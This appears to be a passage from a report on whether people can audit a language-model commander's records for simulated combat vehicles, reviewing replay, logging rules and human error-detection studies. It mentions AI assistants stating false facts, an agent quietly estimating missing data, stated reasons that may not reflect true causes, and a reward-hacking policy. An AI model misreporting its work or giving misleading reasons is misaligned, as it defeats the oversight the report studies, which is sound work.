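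With this record, an investigator can replay exactly what happened. Rerunning the planner may not reproduce it, since the same input can produce a different order.

The usual cause is deliberate randomness. A language model gives a score $z_i$ to each possible next piece of text, and software converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

It then draws one piece at random. Lowering the temperature $T$ towards zero makes the model pick the highest-scoring piece nearly every time. If "Attack" and "Support" have similar scores at an ordinary temperature, the same report could lead to either order for vehicle 3.

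Even at temperature zero, outputs can vary, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the result depends on the order of addition. In standard double-precision arithmetic, $(10^{16} + 1) - 10^{16}$ is 0, while $(10^{16} - 10^{16}) + 1$ is 1. A server may group its additions differently depending on how many requests it is handling, which slightly changes the model's word scores. This rarely matters, but it can reverse a near tie between "Attack" and "Support", and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that word.

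The input may also be less identical than it seems. A company can update a model without changing its name, and an agent can depend on stored information that the log omits. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) treats this as a separate problem of deciding which reconstructed situations are good enough to analyse. Wang and colleagues' planner is a favourable case because it is a fine-tuned version of a small, freely downloadable model, so an auditor could store the exact weights with the log.

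Randomness also means that one successful rerun proves little. According to *Repairs for Whom?* (2026), the *DoVer* method accepts a proposed fix if it succeeds in two of three reruns. Suppose the team would win 30% of reruns anyway, with nothing changed. A useless fix would then pass with probability

$$3(0.3)^2(0.7) + (0.3)^3 = 0.216$$

or more than one time in five. The investigator therefore needs reruns with the original order as well, like the placebo group in a drug trial. *ReplayRCA* (2026) makes this comparison. It also cautions that a change that rescues a run need not correct the earliest cause. If the report misplaced an opponent, an order to retreat might have saved vehicle 3, although the planner had no reason to give one.

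In a simulator, the investigator can restore the arena and continue from the changed order. After a real engagement, they can rerun the planner on the logged report and see whether the order changes, but they can't test how the opponents would have responded.

### What official rules require

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires the technology and data behind an autonomous weapon to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", but that clause doesn't list what a system has to log. The directive's principle of traceability covers auditable methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation. Most of these describe how people built the system, so a developer could have excellent design documents and still be unable to reconstruct one order to vehicle 3.

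This wording may already be out of date. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the department that month with concerns about a rapid revision, and asked how it would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing. A bill described in Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* comes closer to requiring a decision log. It would require autonomous weapons to "maintain records of target selection data and logic". If a language-model commander's stated reasons were enough to count as "logic", the record could be complete and still misleading.

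NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI combine explainability and traceability in one principle. It calls for applications that people can appropriately understand, with the help of review methods, sources and procedures. Like the US principle, it sets an aim but doesn't specify what record to keep.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, partly to help identify risks and monitor the system in use. It doesn't require that anyone be able to rerun a decision. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a language-model commander that needed automatic logs in a high-risk civilian role would not need them under the Act if an army used it only for defence.

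## Whether people can find errors by reading the record

An auditor can miss a fault even when the log contains everything needed to rerun the decision. Suppose the log of a lost game includes a situation report that gives the wrong position for vehicle 2. An operator may like the log and trust the commander more after reading it, yet not notice the error. Researchers often measure liking and trust because a questionnaire is enough, but only evidence that readers detect errors directly supports a claim of auditability. To measure detection, researchers need logs with faults they already know about.

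### Plans that people like and trust

A coding agent (a language model that writes and changes software) can produce a plan for a person to approve before it starts work. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) presents a tool that divides such a plan into marked assumptions, decisions and tests, and lets the reader comment on each. Sixteen developers used the tool for one task and the agent's ordinary plan mode for another.

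| Measure | Structured plan | Ordinary plan |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling of control, out of 5 | 4.13 | 3.25 |
| Trust in the tool, out of 5 | 3.81 | 3.25 |
| Willingness to let the agent carry out the plan, out of 5 | 3.88 | 3.38 |
| Minutes of review and revision | 18.0 | 8.2 |

Fifteen of the 16 developers said the structured plan helped them better understand what the agent would do, but a comprehension quiz showed no significant difference. The quiz had only three questions, two of them about the existing software, so it could easily have missed a real gain. Even so, the developers became more willing to approve plans without any measured improvement in their understanding.

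They used some of the extra time to ask for tests or evidence, which they did 20 times with the structured plans and 6 times with the ordinary ones. We don't know whether the extra requests helped them catch more faults, because Felder and colleagues planted none. There may have been few to catch, since all 32 approved plans led to software that passed the researchers' tests, and so did 16 runs with no plan.

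### Repairing a plan for several agents

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is closer to command, because it studies a system, AMBIPOM, whose plans divide a job among several agents. AMBIPOM draws each plan as a graph. Each box is a step for one of four agents, which handle code, mathematics, web search and common sense, and the arrows show which results each step needs. Users can change a plan's meaning by telling the planner in words what to fix, or its structure by editing the boxes and arrows themselves.

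Thirteen people at an industrial research lab each received eight questions, each with a draft plan that could contain errors. One question asked for the average number of chapters in the Harry Potter books. Participants had to repair the plan, run it and submit an answer. They answered four questions with a basic version of the tool, which allowed comments on the whole plan and simple edits. For the other four, they could also comment on a selected part of the plan, and merge or split steps with the model's help.

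| Measure | Basic tools | Advanced tools |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Essential steps in the final plan, out of 3 | 2.90 | 2.81 |
| Minutes per task | 8.2 | 8.3 |
| Mental effort of editing the structure, out of 7 | 4.4 | 3.9 |

The advanced tools made editing feel easier but didn't lead to better answers. The small difference in correct answers, 37 against 33 out of 52, could be chance. In the basic version, participants said written comments took less effort than direct edits, but thought direct edits matched their intentions better. One participant compared having the model rewrite the whole plan to "rolling a dice".

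The scores for essential steps are more worrying for an auditor. Across both versions, the 104 final plans lost only 15 points for missing steps, but 34 of the answers were wrong, so at least 19 wrong answers came from plans with full marks for essential steps. A reviewer who checked only that every essential step was there would have approved those plans.

The paper also describes a "trust-fatigue paradox", in which trust rises while checking declines. The researchers saw participants inspect intermediate results early in a session and accept plausible ones later, though they give no counts. The evidence that trust rose is weak, because the reported increase, from 3.62 to 5.54 out of 7, compares answers to two different questions. The first asked whether participants trusted information from language models to be accurate, and the second whether they trusted the tool to merge and split steps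 appropriately. A person could easily give both answers without any change in trust.

### Confidence in work that contains a fault

The study closest to a direct test of detection is *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), in which 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning that it broke a requirement but passed the checks that participants could run. The researchers had warned everyone that these checks covered only basic functions.

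Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was nearly as high for faulty solutions as for repaired ones, so a supervisor could not have used it to decide which work to recheck.

Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they resolved the defect and 3.49 when they didn't. They also spent longer on the tasks where they succeeded (10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8), though some of that time presumably went to the repair.

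Programming skill also mattered. Beginners in Python resolved 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers resolved 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If the same is true of command, an experienced tactician might be a better auditor than someone who uses language models every day.

Dissanayake and colleagues also gave participants tasks in which the agent's mistake was obvious. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The sample is small, with six people in the second group. If the effect is real, a visible failure makes people careful only briefly, which would be a problem for anyone who has to read hundreds of mostly sound orders.

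People can also mistake a sensible method for a correct result. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied a web-browsing agent. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of 12 runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six people who reviewed those runs noticed.

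Twelve people then judged whether the agent's finished answers were right, using three kinds of summary:

| Summary | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% |
| Text with links to evidence | 52% | 83% |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |

Each summary came with different questions, so the questions could account for some of the differences. People's explanations are probably better evidence. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. A commander's stated reasons could mislead people in the same way, since "vehicle 2 is outnumbered, so the nearest ally should help" is a sensible argument even when vehicle 2 is not outnumbered.

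In a third study, again with 12 people, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface from what they had learned. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were about 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of 248 people using agents for tasks such as booking flights, also warns that plausible plans can mislead people about how much to trust an agent.

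Presenting a model's reasoning more clearly can still help people find errors in it. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people identified the exact faulty step 85.2% of the time with an interactive graph and 66.1% of the time with ordinary text. The graph helps only with faults visible in the reasoning, so it wouldn't help an auditor detect a false situation report.

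### Whether precise notation is easier to check

Fixed fields and formal rules make a plan easier for software to check, but people may not find them any easier. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, a study from MIT Lincoln Laboratory whose full title begins "Surprisingly Tricky Logic", tested this with signal temporal logic, a notation for rules about how a system behaves over time. For example,

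$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,10]}(x<5) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbf{F}_{[0,10]}(x<5)$$

The rule on the left requires $x$ to be below 5 at every moment from time 0 to time 10, while the rule on the right requires this for at least one moment in that period.

The 62 participants read specifications for the blue team's movements in capture the flag on a grid and decided whether each one guaranteed a win. To win, blue had to bring a flag home and avoid the red team, which never moved. Participants could answer that the specification was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that it allowed blue to lose. Each participant judged 30 cases, with specifications presented as formulas, English text or decision trees, and earned more money for more correct answers.

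If $\varphi$ is the specification and $\pi$ is a plan, a valid specification has to meet two conditions:

$$\exists\,\pi:\ \pi \models \varphi \qquad\text{and}\qquad \forall\,\pi:\ \pi \models \varphi \Rightarrow \pi \text{ wins}$$

At least one plan must satisfy the rules, and every plan that satisfies them must win.

Participants' average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Random guessing among the three answers would average 33%, but half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would average 50%.

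Participants tended to answer "valid". They were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan, though one winning plan is not enough to meet the second condition.

Participants preferred the English version but were not significantly more accurate with it, so the symbols weren't the main problem. Participants more familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying systems, tended to score higher. But the thirteen who rated themselves as familiar were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

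Checking one recorded run is easier, because the auditor doesn't have to consider every possible plan. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) included such a task, in a related notation that the participants had studied. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the data and found higher accuracy than in their own experiment, although the task also had only two possible answers instead of three. Some participants still found it harder to recognise that a run broke the rules than that it followed them.

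A commander's orders are harder to check when their effect depends on how they combine. A single order such as (3, Support, (14, 10)) is easy to read, but it takes more work to see that five readable orders together leave an exit open. A person who has found one way for the plan to succeed may not look for the ways it could fail.

### Evidence from simulated command

Reading also takes attention away from the situation. Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025) measured this in a simulation of guarding a secure site, reported in *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*. Ten employees of the defence company CAE, none with military experience, directed a drone, a patrol boat, guards and other units against threats such as intruders. Each played a quiet round and a busy round without help, and one of each with a language-model assistant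 that suggested the next step and answered questions.

In the busy rounds, participants investigated 83.6% of the 14 threats without the assistant and 67.1% with it, a difference of about two threats. The share they resolved hardly changed. Eye tracking showed they spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant's text, although they asked it only roughly one substantial question per round. They also rated it less trustworthy in the busy rounds.

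Some of the assistant's answers were false. It invented a location for the main entrance, and it confirmed that more armed units were available when there was only one. The researchers noticed these errors in the logs afterwards but didn't measure whether participants noticed them during play. The experiment therefore provides more evidence about the burden of reading advice than about people's ability to find mistakes in it.

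Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe two US Army exercises in July 2025. At the Army War College, a team playing a war game asked Donovan, a Scale AI system running GPT-4o, for an initial plan. The plan ignored resource limits. The team realised this only about 30 minutes into play, and one member still deferred to the plan, saying "The machine said it was okay." With one team and no measured comparison, we can't tell whether officers would have found the error sooner in a colleague's plan.

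In the other exercise, students proposed a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither their proposals nor the system's suggestions accounted for Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf, who fairly describe their evidence as "anecdotal and experiential", treat this as evidence that generative AI can't reason about situations without precedent. One omission can't support such a general claim, especially since nothing in the scenario mentioned Taiwan. It better illustrates a different problem: if the record omits something the reader has also overlooked, reading it won't reveal the omission.

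### A planted-error test for a commander

No one appears to have published a test of whether experienced operators find errors planted in a language-model commander's records. Such a test would take fairly few resources to run in a simulator.

The researchers first need records without errors. The ground-vehicle commander's reports already contain many mistakes, so the researchers would have to correct each report using the simulator's data, rerun the planner and have experts check the result. They could then plant one error in half of the records.

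| Place | Planted error | Treatment of the rest of the record |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Vehicle 2 is 4 metres north of its true position | Rerun the planner, so that the reasons and orders follow from the false position |
| Reasons | Vehicle 3 is "the nearest ally", though the report shows vehicle 4 closer | Leave the report and orders alone |
| Orders | Vehicle 3 has an order to support vehicle 2, but its waypoint leads away from it | Leave the report and reasons alone |

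The test should rerun the planner after adding an error to the report, because orders based on the true position might reveal the error. A validator should also check every record before people read it, so that the test covers only errors that software would miss.

Different reviewers would then get different parts of the record. One group might get the report and orders, a second might also get the stated reasons, and a third might get all of these plus the overhead image. Without the image, the first two groups would mostly be guessing about the misplaced vehicle, but comparing them would show whether the reasons help people find faulty orders or persuade people to accept those orders.

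Reviewers should mark the faulty entry and explain what is wrong with it, because a reviewer who only says "something looks odd" could have made a lucky guess. They should also rate their confidence and their trust in the commander, and the researchers should record how long they take. The sessions should be long, with errors spread throughout, since the AMBIPOM participants checked less carefully as they got tired.

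The results below are invented. Each group judges 100 records with a planted error and 100 clean ones, and the last two columns show two possible outcomes of adding the stated reasons.

| Measure | Report and orders | Reasons added, outcome A | Reasons added, outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 60 | 45 | 45 |
| False alarms on clean records | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Minutes per record | 6 | 4 | 4 |
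| Confidence, out of 5 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Trust in the commander, out of 5 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Sensitivity, $d'$ | 1.09 | 1.16 | 0.72 |

In both outcomes, trust and confidence rise while people find fewer errors. On a questionnaire, the reasons would appear to help, and the time saved would look like a further benefit.

The last row separates two explanations for the missed errors. It uses a standard measure from signal detection theory,

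$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $H$ is the share of faulty records that reviewers catch, $F$ is the share of clean records that they wrongly flag, and $z$ converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A higher $d'$ means that reviewers are better at telling faulty records from clean ones.

In outcome A, reviewers can tell faulty orders from sound ones about as well as before, but the reasons have made them more likely to approve any order. Stricter instructions might fix that. In outcome B, the reasons have made the faults harder to recognise, and it might be better to hide the reasons until the reviewer has judged the orders.

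Overall accuracy would be a poor substitute for these measures, because faults are usually rarer in real use. Suppose 20 of 1,000 records are faulty. At the rates in the first column, reviewers would find 12 faults and raise 196 false alarms, so 79.6% of their judgements would be right. In outcome A, they would find 9 faults and raise 98 false alarms, so their accuracy would rise to 89.1% even though they missed three more faults.

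The test also needs many more judgements than most of these studies collected. Even with 100 faulty records per group, if reviewers found the fault in 60 records in one group and 45 in the other, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 1 to 29 percentage points. It would be wider if a few people made most of the judgements, since reviewers differ in skill. Some faults are also much harder to find than others. In the Python study, the share of people who resolved the silent defect ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a test with only one or two planted errors could make the same kind of record look easy or very hard to audit, depending on which errors were chosen.

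## Comparison with rule-based, reactive and learned controllers

The reason a rule-based controller logs for an action is the cause of that action, which isn't guaranteed with a language-model commander. If the logged reason for vehicle 3's attack is that an opponent was visible and within range, then the program tested that condition, found it true and attacked. An auditor can also read the code to see what the program would have done otherwise. Unless the rules use random numbers, the same input always produces the same trace.

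### The eleven rules behind the commander

The expert system that Wang and colleagues used to train their ground-vehicle commander works this way. It begins by calculating three kinds of score:

- **Threat**, for each opponent. Every opponent adds a bell-shaped hill to a map of the arena. The hill's height depends on the opponent's zone and on how many vehicles from each team are nearby. An opponent's threat is the height of the map at its position, divided by the highest point anywhere.
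- **Danger**, for each of the team's own vehicles. Nearby opponents raise it and nearby allies lower it, with adjustments for distance, visibility, position and speed.
- **Cost**, for a particular vehicle attacking a particular opponent. It adds up the distance, the angle between the vehicle's heading and the opponent, and the opponent's threat, then subtracts a bonus if the opponent is in sight. The cost for a pair of vehicles also includes a penalty that is smallest when they approach at right angles to each other.

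The rules then turn these scores into actions, and rules in a higher tier take priority.

| Tier | Rule | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R1 | One opponent is left | Attack |
| 1 | R2 | The team has one vehicle left against several | Retreat |
| 1 | R3 | A visible opponent is within engagement range | Attack |
| 1 | R4 | A hidden opponent is within threat range | Retreat |
| 2 | R5 | A pair has a low cost against an opponent hidden from one of them, and is far apart or at a wide angle | One contains, one supports |
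| 2 | R6 | The same, but the pair is close together and at a narrow angle | One lures, one intercepts |
| 2 | R7 | A pair has a low cost and both are in little danger | Cooperate |
| 3 | R8 | Danger, threat and cost are all low | Attack |
| 3 | R9 | Danger is low and some opponent has a low cost | Contain |
| 3 | R10 | Danger is low and no opponent has a low cost | Support |
| 3 | R11 | None of R8 to R10 applies | Retreat |

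Suppose no rule in the first two tiers applies to vehicle 3. Its danger is 0.4, and the opponent with the lowest attack cost (0.6) has a threat of 0.5. The thresholds below are invented because Wang and colleagues don't give theirs. The last column shows the effect of lowering only the cost limit, from 0.7 to 0.5.

| Rule | Test | Cost limit 0.7 | Cost limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R8 | Danger below 0.5, threat below 0.6, cost below the limit | True: attack | False |
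| R9 | Danger below 0.8, cost below the limit | Not reached | False |
| R10 | Danger below 0.8, no opponent below the limit | Not reached | True: support |

Vehicle 3 attacked instead of supporting an ally because the cost of attacking was below 0.7. An auditor can confirm this by changing one number, and doesn't have to wonder whether something outside the record also affected the decision.

The rules also allow conclusions about every possible game. R9 and R10 share a danger threshold, $\delta_{\text{contain}}$, and one of them always applies to a vehicle below it. If R8's danger threshold is no higher, then for any vehicle that reaches the third tier,

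$$\text{retreat} \iff D \ge \delta_{\text{contain}}$$

where $D$ is the vehicle's danger. This holds for any arrangement of vehicles and obstacles. Testing a language-model planner on thousands of reports could make a similar statement about it likely, but couldn't prove it.

### Where the rules become hard to follow

The trace records a cost of 0.6 as the reason for the attack, but that number is a weighted sum and could describe either a distant opponent straight ahead or a close one behind the vehicle. A reader can't tell which without the weights and the separate terms.

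The names of the scores can also mislead. One factor in the height of an opponent's hill is

$$\frac{n_{\text{own}}+1}{n_{\text{opp}}+1}$$

where $n_{\text{own}}$ is the number of the commander's vehicles near that opponent and $n_{\text{opp}}$ is the number of opponents there. With two of the commander's vehicles and one opponent nearby, the factor is 1.5. With the numbers reversed, it is 0.67. Being outnumbered therefore raises an opponent's own contribution to the threat map, which few people would guess from the word "threat". (Its teammates add hills of their own, so the total can still go the other way.)

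Threat is also measured relative to the highest point on the map. Suppose the map's height is 3 at the opponent near vehicle 3 and 4.5 at its peak. The threat is 0.67, too high for R8 to order an attack. If some opponents at the far end of the arena then bunch together and raise the peak to 6, the threat near vehicle 3 falls to 0.5, and vehicle 3 attacks although nothing around it has changed. Wang and colleagues class R8 as a local rule, but its result here depends on distant opponents. The trace would correctly show that the threat was below 0.6, but most readers would conclude that the nearby opponent had become less dangerous.

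Rules can conflict too. If vehicle 3 is the last of its team and one of two remaining opponents is visible and within range, R2 calls for a retreat and R3 for an attack. Both rules are in the first tier, and Wang and colleagues don't specify an order within it. The vehicle retreats if the program checks the rules in numerical order. The earlier test of the planner's stated reasons, which uses a last surviving vehicle, depends on that order, so an auditor would have to check the code before using the test.

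Eleven rules make 55 pairs that might interact, which a patient person could check. R1, later called XCON, the computer company DEC's program for configuring customers' computers, was much larger. Wright (1993) reports estimates of as many as 6,000 rules, or about 18 million pairs, and says that DEC expected 40% to 50% of the program's product knowledge to change each year. The most serious drawback was the difficulty of keeping the rules current, consistent and valid. Each decision still had a trace, but it would have been very hard to foresee what a new rule would do.

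A trace also can't establish that a rule is good. The designers of MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, added a command that displayed the rule behind the program's current question. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, they thought an English version of the rule would give a doctor a "partial justification" for the question. William Clancey, who joined the project in 1975, found even a simple rule about the antibiotic tetracycline and young children hard to understand. Tetracycline can stain developing teeth, but a rule can work without containing that fact. *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993) describes explanations of why a rule exists as design rationales written after the fact, which help people interpret and improve the rule but don't prove it correct.

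### Simple robots, unpredictable groups

A reactive controller may also consist of rules, but each unit responds only to what it senses at that moment. This makes a single unit's behavior very easy to explain, though the group's behavior can be much harder to explain.

A well-known example comes from a 2014 paper by Gauci and colleagues, who wanted small two-wheeled robots to gather in one place. The robots had no memory and no way to communicate. Each had one sensor, which detected whether another robot was directly in front of it. The whole controller was four numbers:

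$$(-0.7,\ -1,\ 1,\ -1)$$

The first two numbers are the speeds of the left and right wheels, as fractions of top speed, when no other robot is ahead. They make the robot reverse in a circle. The last two are the wheel speeds when it detects another robot, and they make the first robot spin on the spot. A log of the sensor's yes-or-no readings would be enough to explain every movement.

The robots usually gathered in simulations and physical tests, and Gauci and colleagues offered a proof that two robots always would. Steinberg and Solovey (2025), in *Impossibility of Self-Organized Aggregation without Computation*, found a hidden assumption in that proof. Two robots can reverse around the same circle forever without either facing the other. In 10,000 simulated runs with random starting positions, the controller failed to bring two robots together 4.24% of the time.

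Larger groups can fail in other ways. When two robots are back to back with nothing in front of them, each blocks the other from reversing, and several such pairs can stay stuck in different places. Steinberg and Solovey sorted all possible four-number controllers into 36 types and found a counterexample for each, proving that none of them can gather groups of every size from every starting position.

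An error in a published proof about two robots with a four-number controller stood for about a decade, although anyone could have explained each robot's every move. The controller's simplicity eventually made a proof of impossibility feasible, but such proofs are uncommon. Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, describe a view among researchers that the only way to learn what a swarm will do is to "press play and find out". *Exploring Behavior Discovery Methods for Heterogeneous Swarms of Limited-Capability Robots* (2023) did roughly that, and found 23 distinct group behaviours from mixtures of two types of robot, where each mixture's controller is a list of nine numbers. People had to decide what counted as a distinct behaviour, which the paper acknowledges is subjective.

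Joint decisions are easier to audit under a central commander than in a reactive team. If three vehicles guarding an exit each follow the rule "go to the nearest ally under attack", all three may leave without any log containing a plan to abandon the exit. A central commander would have to write all three orders in one plan, so a validator with a rule about guarding exits could reject them before any vehicle moves.

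### What behaviour trees add

The eleven rules leave the order within a tier unclear, whereas the layout of a behaviour tree fixes the order. Software regularly sends a signal, called a tick, to the top of the tree. Fallback nodes try their branches from left to right until one succeeds or is still in progress. Sequence nodes work through their branches in the same order until one fails or is still in progress.

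Hösch and colleagues built a tree for their shooting game that checks whether an agent should retreat because its health is low, then whether it should secure the zone, then whether it should fight a visible enemy. If none of these applies, the agent moves towards the zone. When an agent is fighting, an auditor can see from the trace that the conditions for retreating and securing the zone failed and that an enemy was visible. The tree also lets teammates share data, so that one defends the perimeter while the other secures the zone. An auditor may therefore need one agent's log to explain the other's choice.

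Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025), in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, use the structure of a behaviour tree to answer questions of the form "why this and not that?" Their program changes one earlier value at a time, recalculates the tree, and keeps the changes that would have led to the other action. If no single change works, it tries two together, and so on. In one example, a robot leading a memory exercise ends the session instead of repeating a sequence. The explanation is that the user's frustration was 0.8, and the robot would have repeated the sequence at 0.7 or below.

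To test the program, Love and colleagues changed one starting value in a simulation, found the first point where the robot behaved differently, and asked for an explanation. The program's explanation included the changed value in all 196 cases where the memory-exercise robot's behaviour differed. They then gave two language models the tree, the simulation's causal rules, the log and examples of correct explanations. Depending on the prompt, Phi-4 included the changed value 6% or 20% of the time, and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 included it 45% or 53% of the time.

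The perfect score for finding the true cause mostly confirms that the search works, because the program searches through possible changes using the same functions that control the simulated robot. The program also returned as many as 37 explanations for one event, and nobody tested whether people could use them. The method needs a correct model of how the robot's surroundings behave and assumes that nothing is random. Both language models are now old, and stronger ones would probably score higher.

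Even so, the language models' results are a reason for caution about having a model explain a controller's log. The models often missed the true cause, although the prompt contained enough information to identify it. A language-model planner has no equivalent list of the inputs each step uses, so a search like this would have to treat every word of the report as a possible cause.

Designers often call behaviour trees interpretable without testing the claim. *Interpretable Robot Control via Structured Behavior Trees and Large Language Models* (2025) supports its conclusions with success rates for understanding and carrying out commands. In *Shared Autonomy through LLMs and Reinforcement Learning*, Caissutti, Marinelli and colleagues (2025) say that a tree will provide "interpretable and flexible mission control" for underwater robots that inspect ships, but they set up the mission phases by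 hand and hadn't finished integrating the tree. A tree's structure partly justifies the claim because it provides a real trace of execution, but this doesn't show that an operator can follow a tree with hundreds of nodes.

### What learned policies lack

A policy trained by reinforcement learning has no named conditions that a trace could record. One controller in the shooting game learned the whole task by itself. It takes 20 numbers, such as the agent's health and the angle to an enemy, and passes them through two layers of 128 artificial neurons to produce movement, jumping and firing. By a rough count, the network has 20,000 adjustable weights. An auditor could repeat the calculation exactly and still not find a step that means "the enemy is too close".

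The auditor can change an input, such as the enemy's distance, and see whether the agent still fires. This tests whether the input causes the action, but the agent states no reasons or orders between the two that the auditor could check.

The training rewards are readable, but they describe what the designers encouraged, which may differ from what the policy learned. This policy earned 10 points for winning, 3 for a kill and 0.02 for each step in the goal zone. It killed about two opponents for every death, by far the best ratio of the three controllers, but won only 16.8% of its games against the tree. Players noticed that it shot at them from a distance without entering the zone. It may have done so because one kill earned as much as 150 steps in the zone. Testing this would require retraining the policy with different rewards.

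### A language model and a tree with the same four skills

The most useful comparison for command comes from the same experiment, at the games company Electronic Arts. A language model, Gemma 3 27B, chose Navigate, Combat, Secure or Retreat for each agent about twice a second. The behaviour tree chose among the same four skills. Of 1,000 games, the tree won 51.5%, the language model 46.4%, and the rest were draws.

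Hösch and colleagues call this performance "statistically equivalent" because $p = 0.103$, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten if the two were equally good. But failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. The 95% confidence interval for the tree's lead runs from about −1 to 11 percentage points, so the tree may be clearly better.

They also measured how varied each controller's switches between skills were, using entropy:

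$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$, and entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and four equally likely skills have 2 bits, the maximum for four outcomes. The tree scored 2.47 bits and the language model 3.19. Since both scores exceed 2, the outcomes are presumably pairs of skills, such as "from Navigate to Combat", although Hösch and colleagues don't give their formula. The tree's switches were about as varied as 5.5 equally likely pairs, and the language model's were about as varied as 9.1.

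This is a measure of variety, and an auditor needs to know something else, which is how uncertain the action remains once the situation is known. For action $A$ and situation $S$, that is the conditional entropy $H(A\mid S)$. A tree without random choices has

$$H(A\mid S)=0$$

however varied its play, because all the variety comes from the situations it meets. A controller that picked skills at random would reach the maximum of 4 bits for pairs, and knowing the situation wouldn't help anyone predict it. Low conditional entropy isn't enough for interpretability either, since a fixed neural network can also have a value of zero. The reader still needs some way to work out the answer.

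The language model's extra variety could come from responding to more of the situation. Some of it could also be error, since Hösch and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes switched skills too early. The log doesn't show how much of the variety was error, because the prompt demanded an instant reply of two numbers, such as "1,3", and banned explanations and reasoning. The model therefore stated no reasons for its decisions, while the tree has a complete trace.

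Fifteen people also played against all three controllers. Nine said the language model's team played most like competent humans, five chose the policy that had learned the whole task, and one chose the tree. The language model's average rating for human-likeness was 2.8 out of 5, compared with 2.0 for the tree.

The players' comments suggest that they rated the tree lower partly because it was predictable. Eight of the 14 published comments on it mention its trips to restore health. One player wrote, "They all went to generate health at the same health percentage." That player had worked out one of the tree's rules by playing against it, which is a fairly practical form of simulatability. The language model's agents collected health more often, but only three of the 14 comments on them mention it. A player who found them the most human-like wrote, "I saw no direct pattern of how the players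 behaved." An auditor would consider this lack of pattern a problem, although it is praise for an opponent in a game.

The ratings may not reflect the language model's choices. Several players said jumping made agents seem human, but the language model doesn't decide when to jump. Its agents moved and fired using learned policies, while Hösch and colleagues describe the tree as having "rule-based controls". The tree's agents hit with 96% of their shots and the language model's agents with 32%, so the two systems probably used different executors for skills with the same names. A fair test of the two decision-makers would use the same executor for both.

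Against human teams, the language model's agents won 25.6% of 90 games and the tree's won 13.3%, perhaps because people learned to exploit the tree's predictability or because the executors differed. A designer who mainly needs to explain decisions afterwards should still prefer the tree in this experiment, because it did at least as well as the language model in their direct games and its log contains the actual reason for every choice.

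### When the planner departs from its teacher

Wang and colleagues base their strongest claim for their commander over rules on the encirclement in their annotated game, where two vehicles surrounded two opponents instead of striking one together. The expert system might have done the same. None of its rules describes two vehicles surrounding two opponents, but it can use R9 to assign each of two vehicles to contain an opponent. If they approached from opposite sides, the result would look like an encirclement. Wang and colleagues could have checked this by running the expert system on the same positions, but they don't report doing so.

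If the expert system had given the same orders, its trace might explain the planner's choice, but wouldn't prove why the planner made it. If the expert system had instead ordered the joint strike, its rules couldn't explain the encirclement, and any reasons the planner wrote in its teacher's style, about low danger and low cost, would have been misleading.

It is hard to claim both that the commander improves on the rules it was trained on and that this training makes its explanations credible. The training lends the explanations some credibility only where the commander does what the rules would do. Where it improves on them, the auditor needs intervention tests. An auditor could run the expert system beside the commander and flag every order on which they differ. If they agreed on 850 of 1,000 orders, the auditor would test the other 150 first.

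Comparing totals would reveal much less than comparing individual orders. Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, use rule-based agents as an "interpretable behavioural baseline" for language-model agents in a game about shared resources. All the rule-based agents in a run have the same fixed preferences, so the researchers can attribute differences between runs to those preferences. But they say they can't directly match the preferences to anything in the language models. Two populations could therefore use up resources at the same rate for different reasons.

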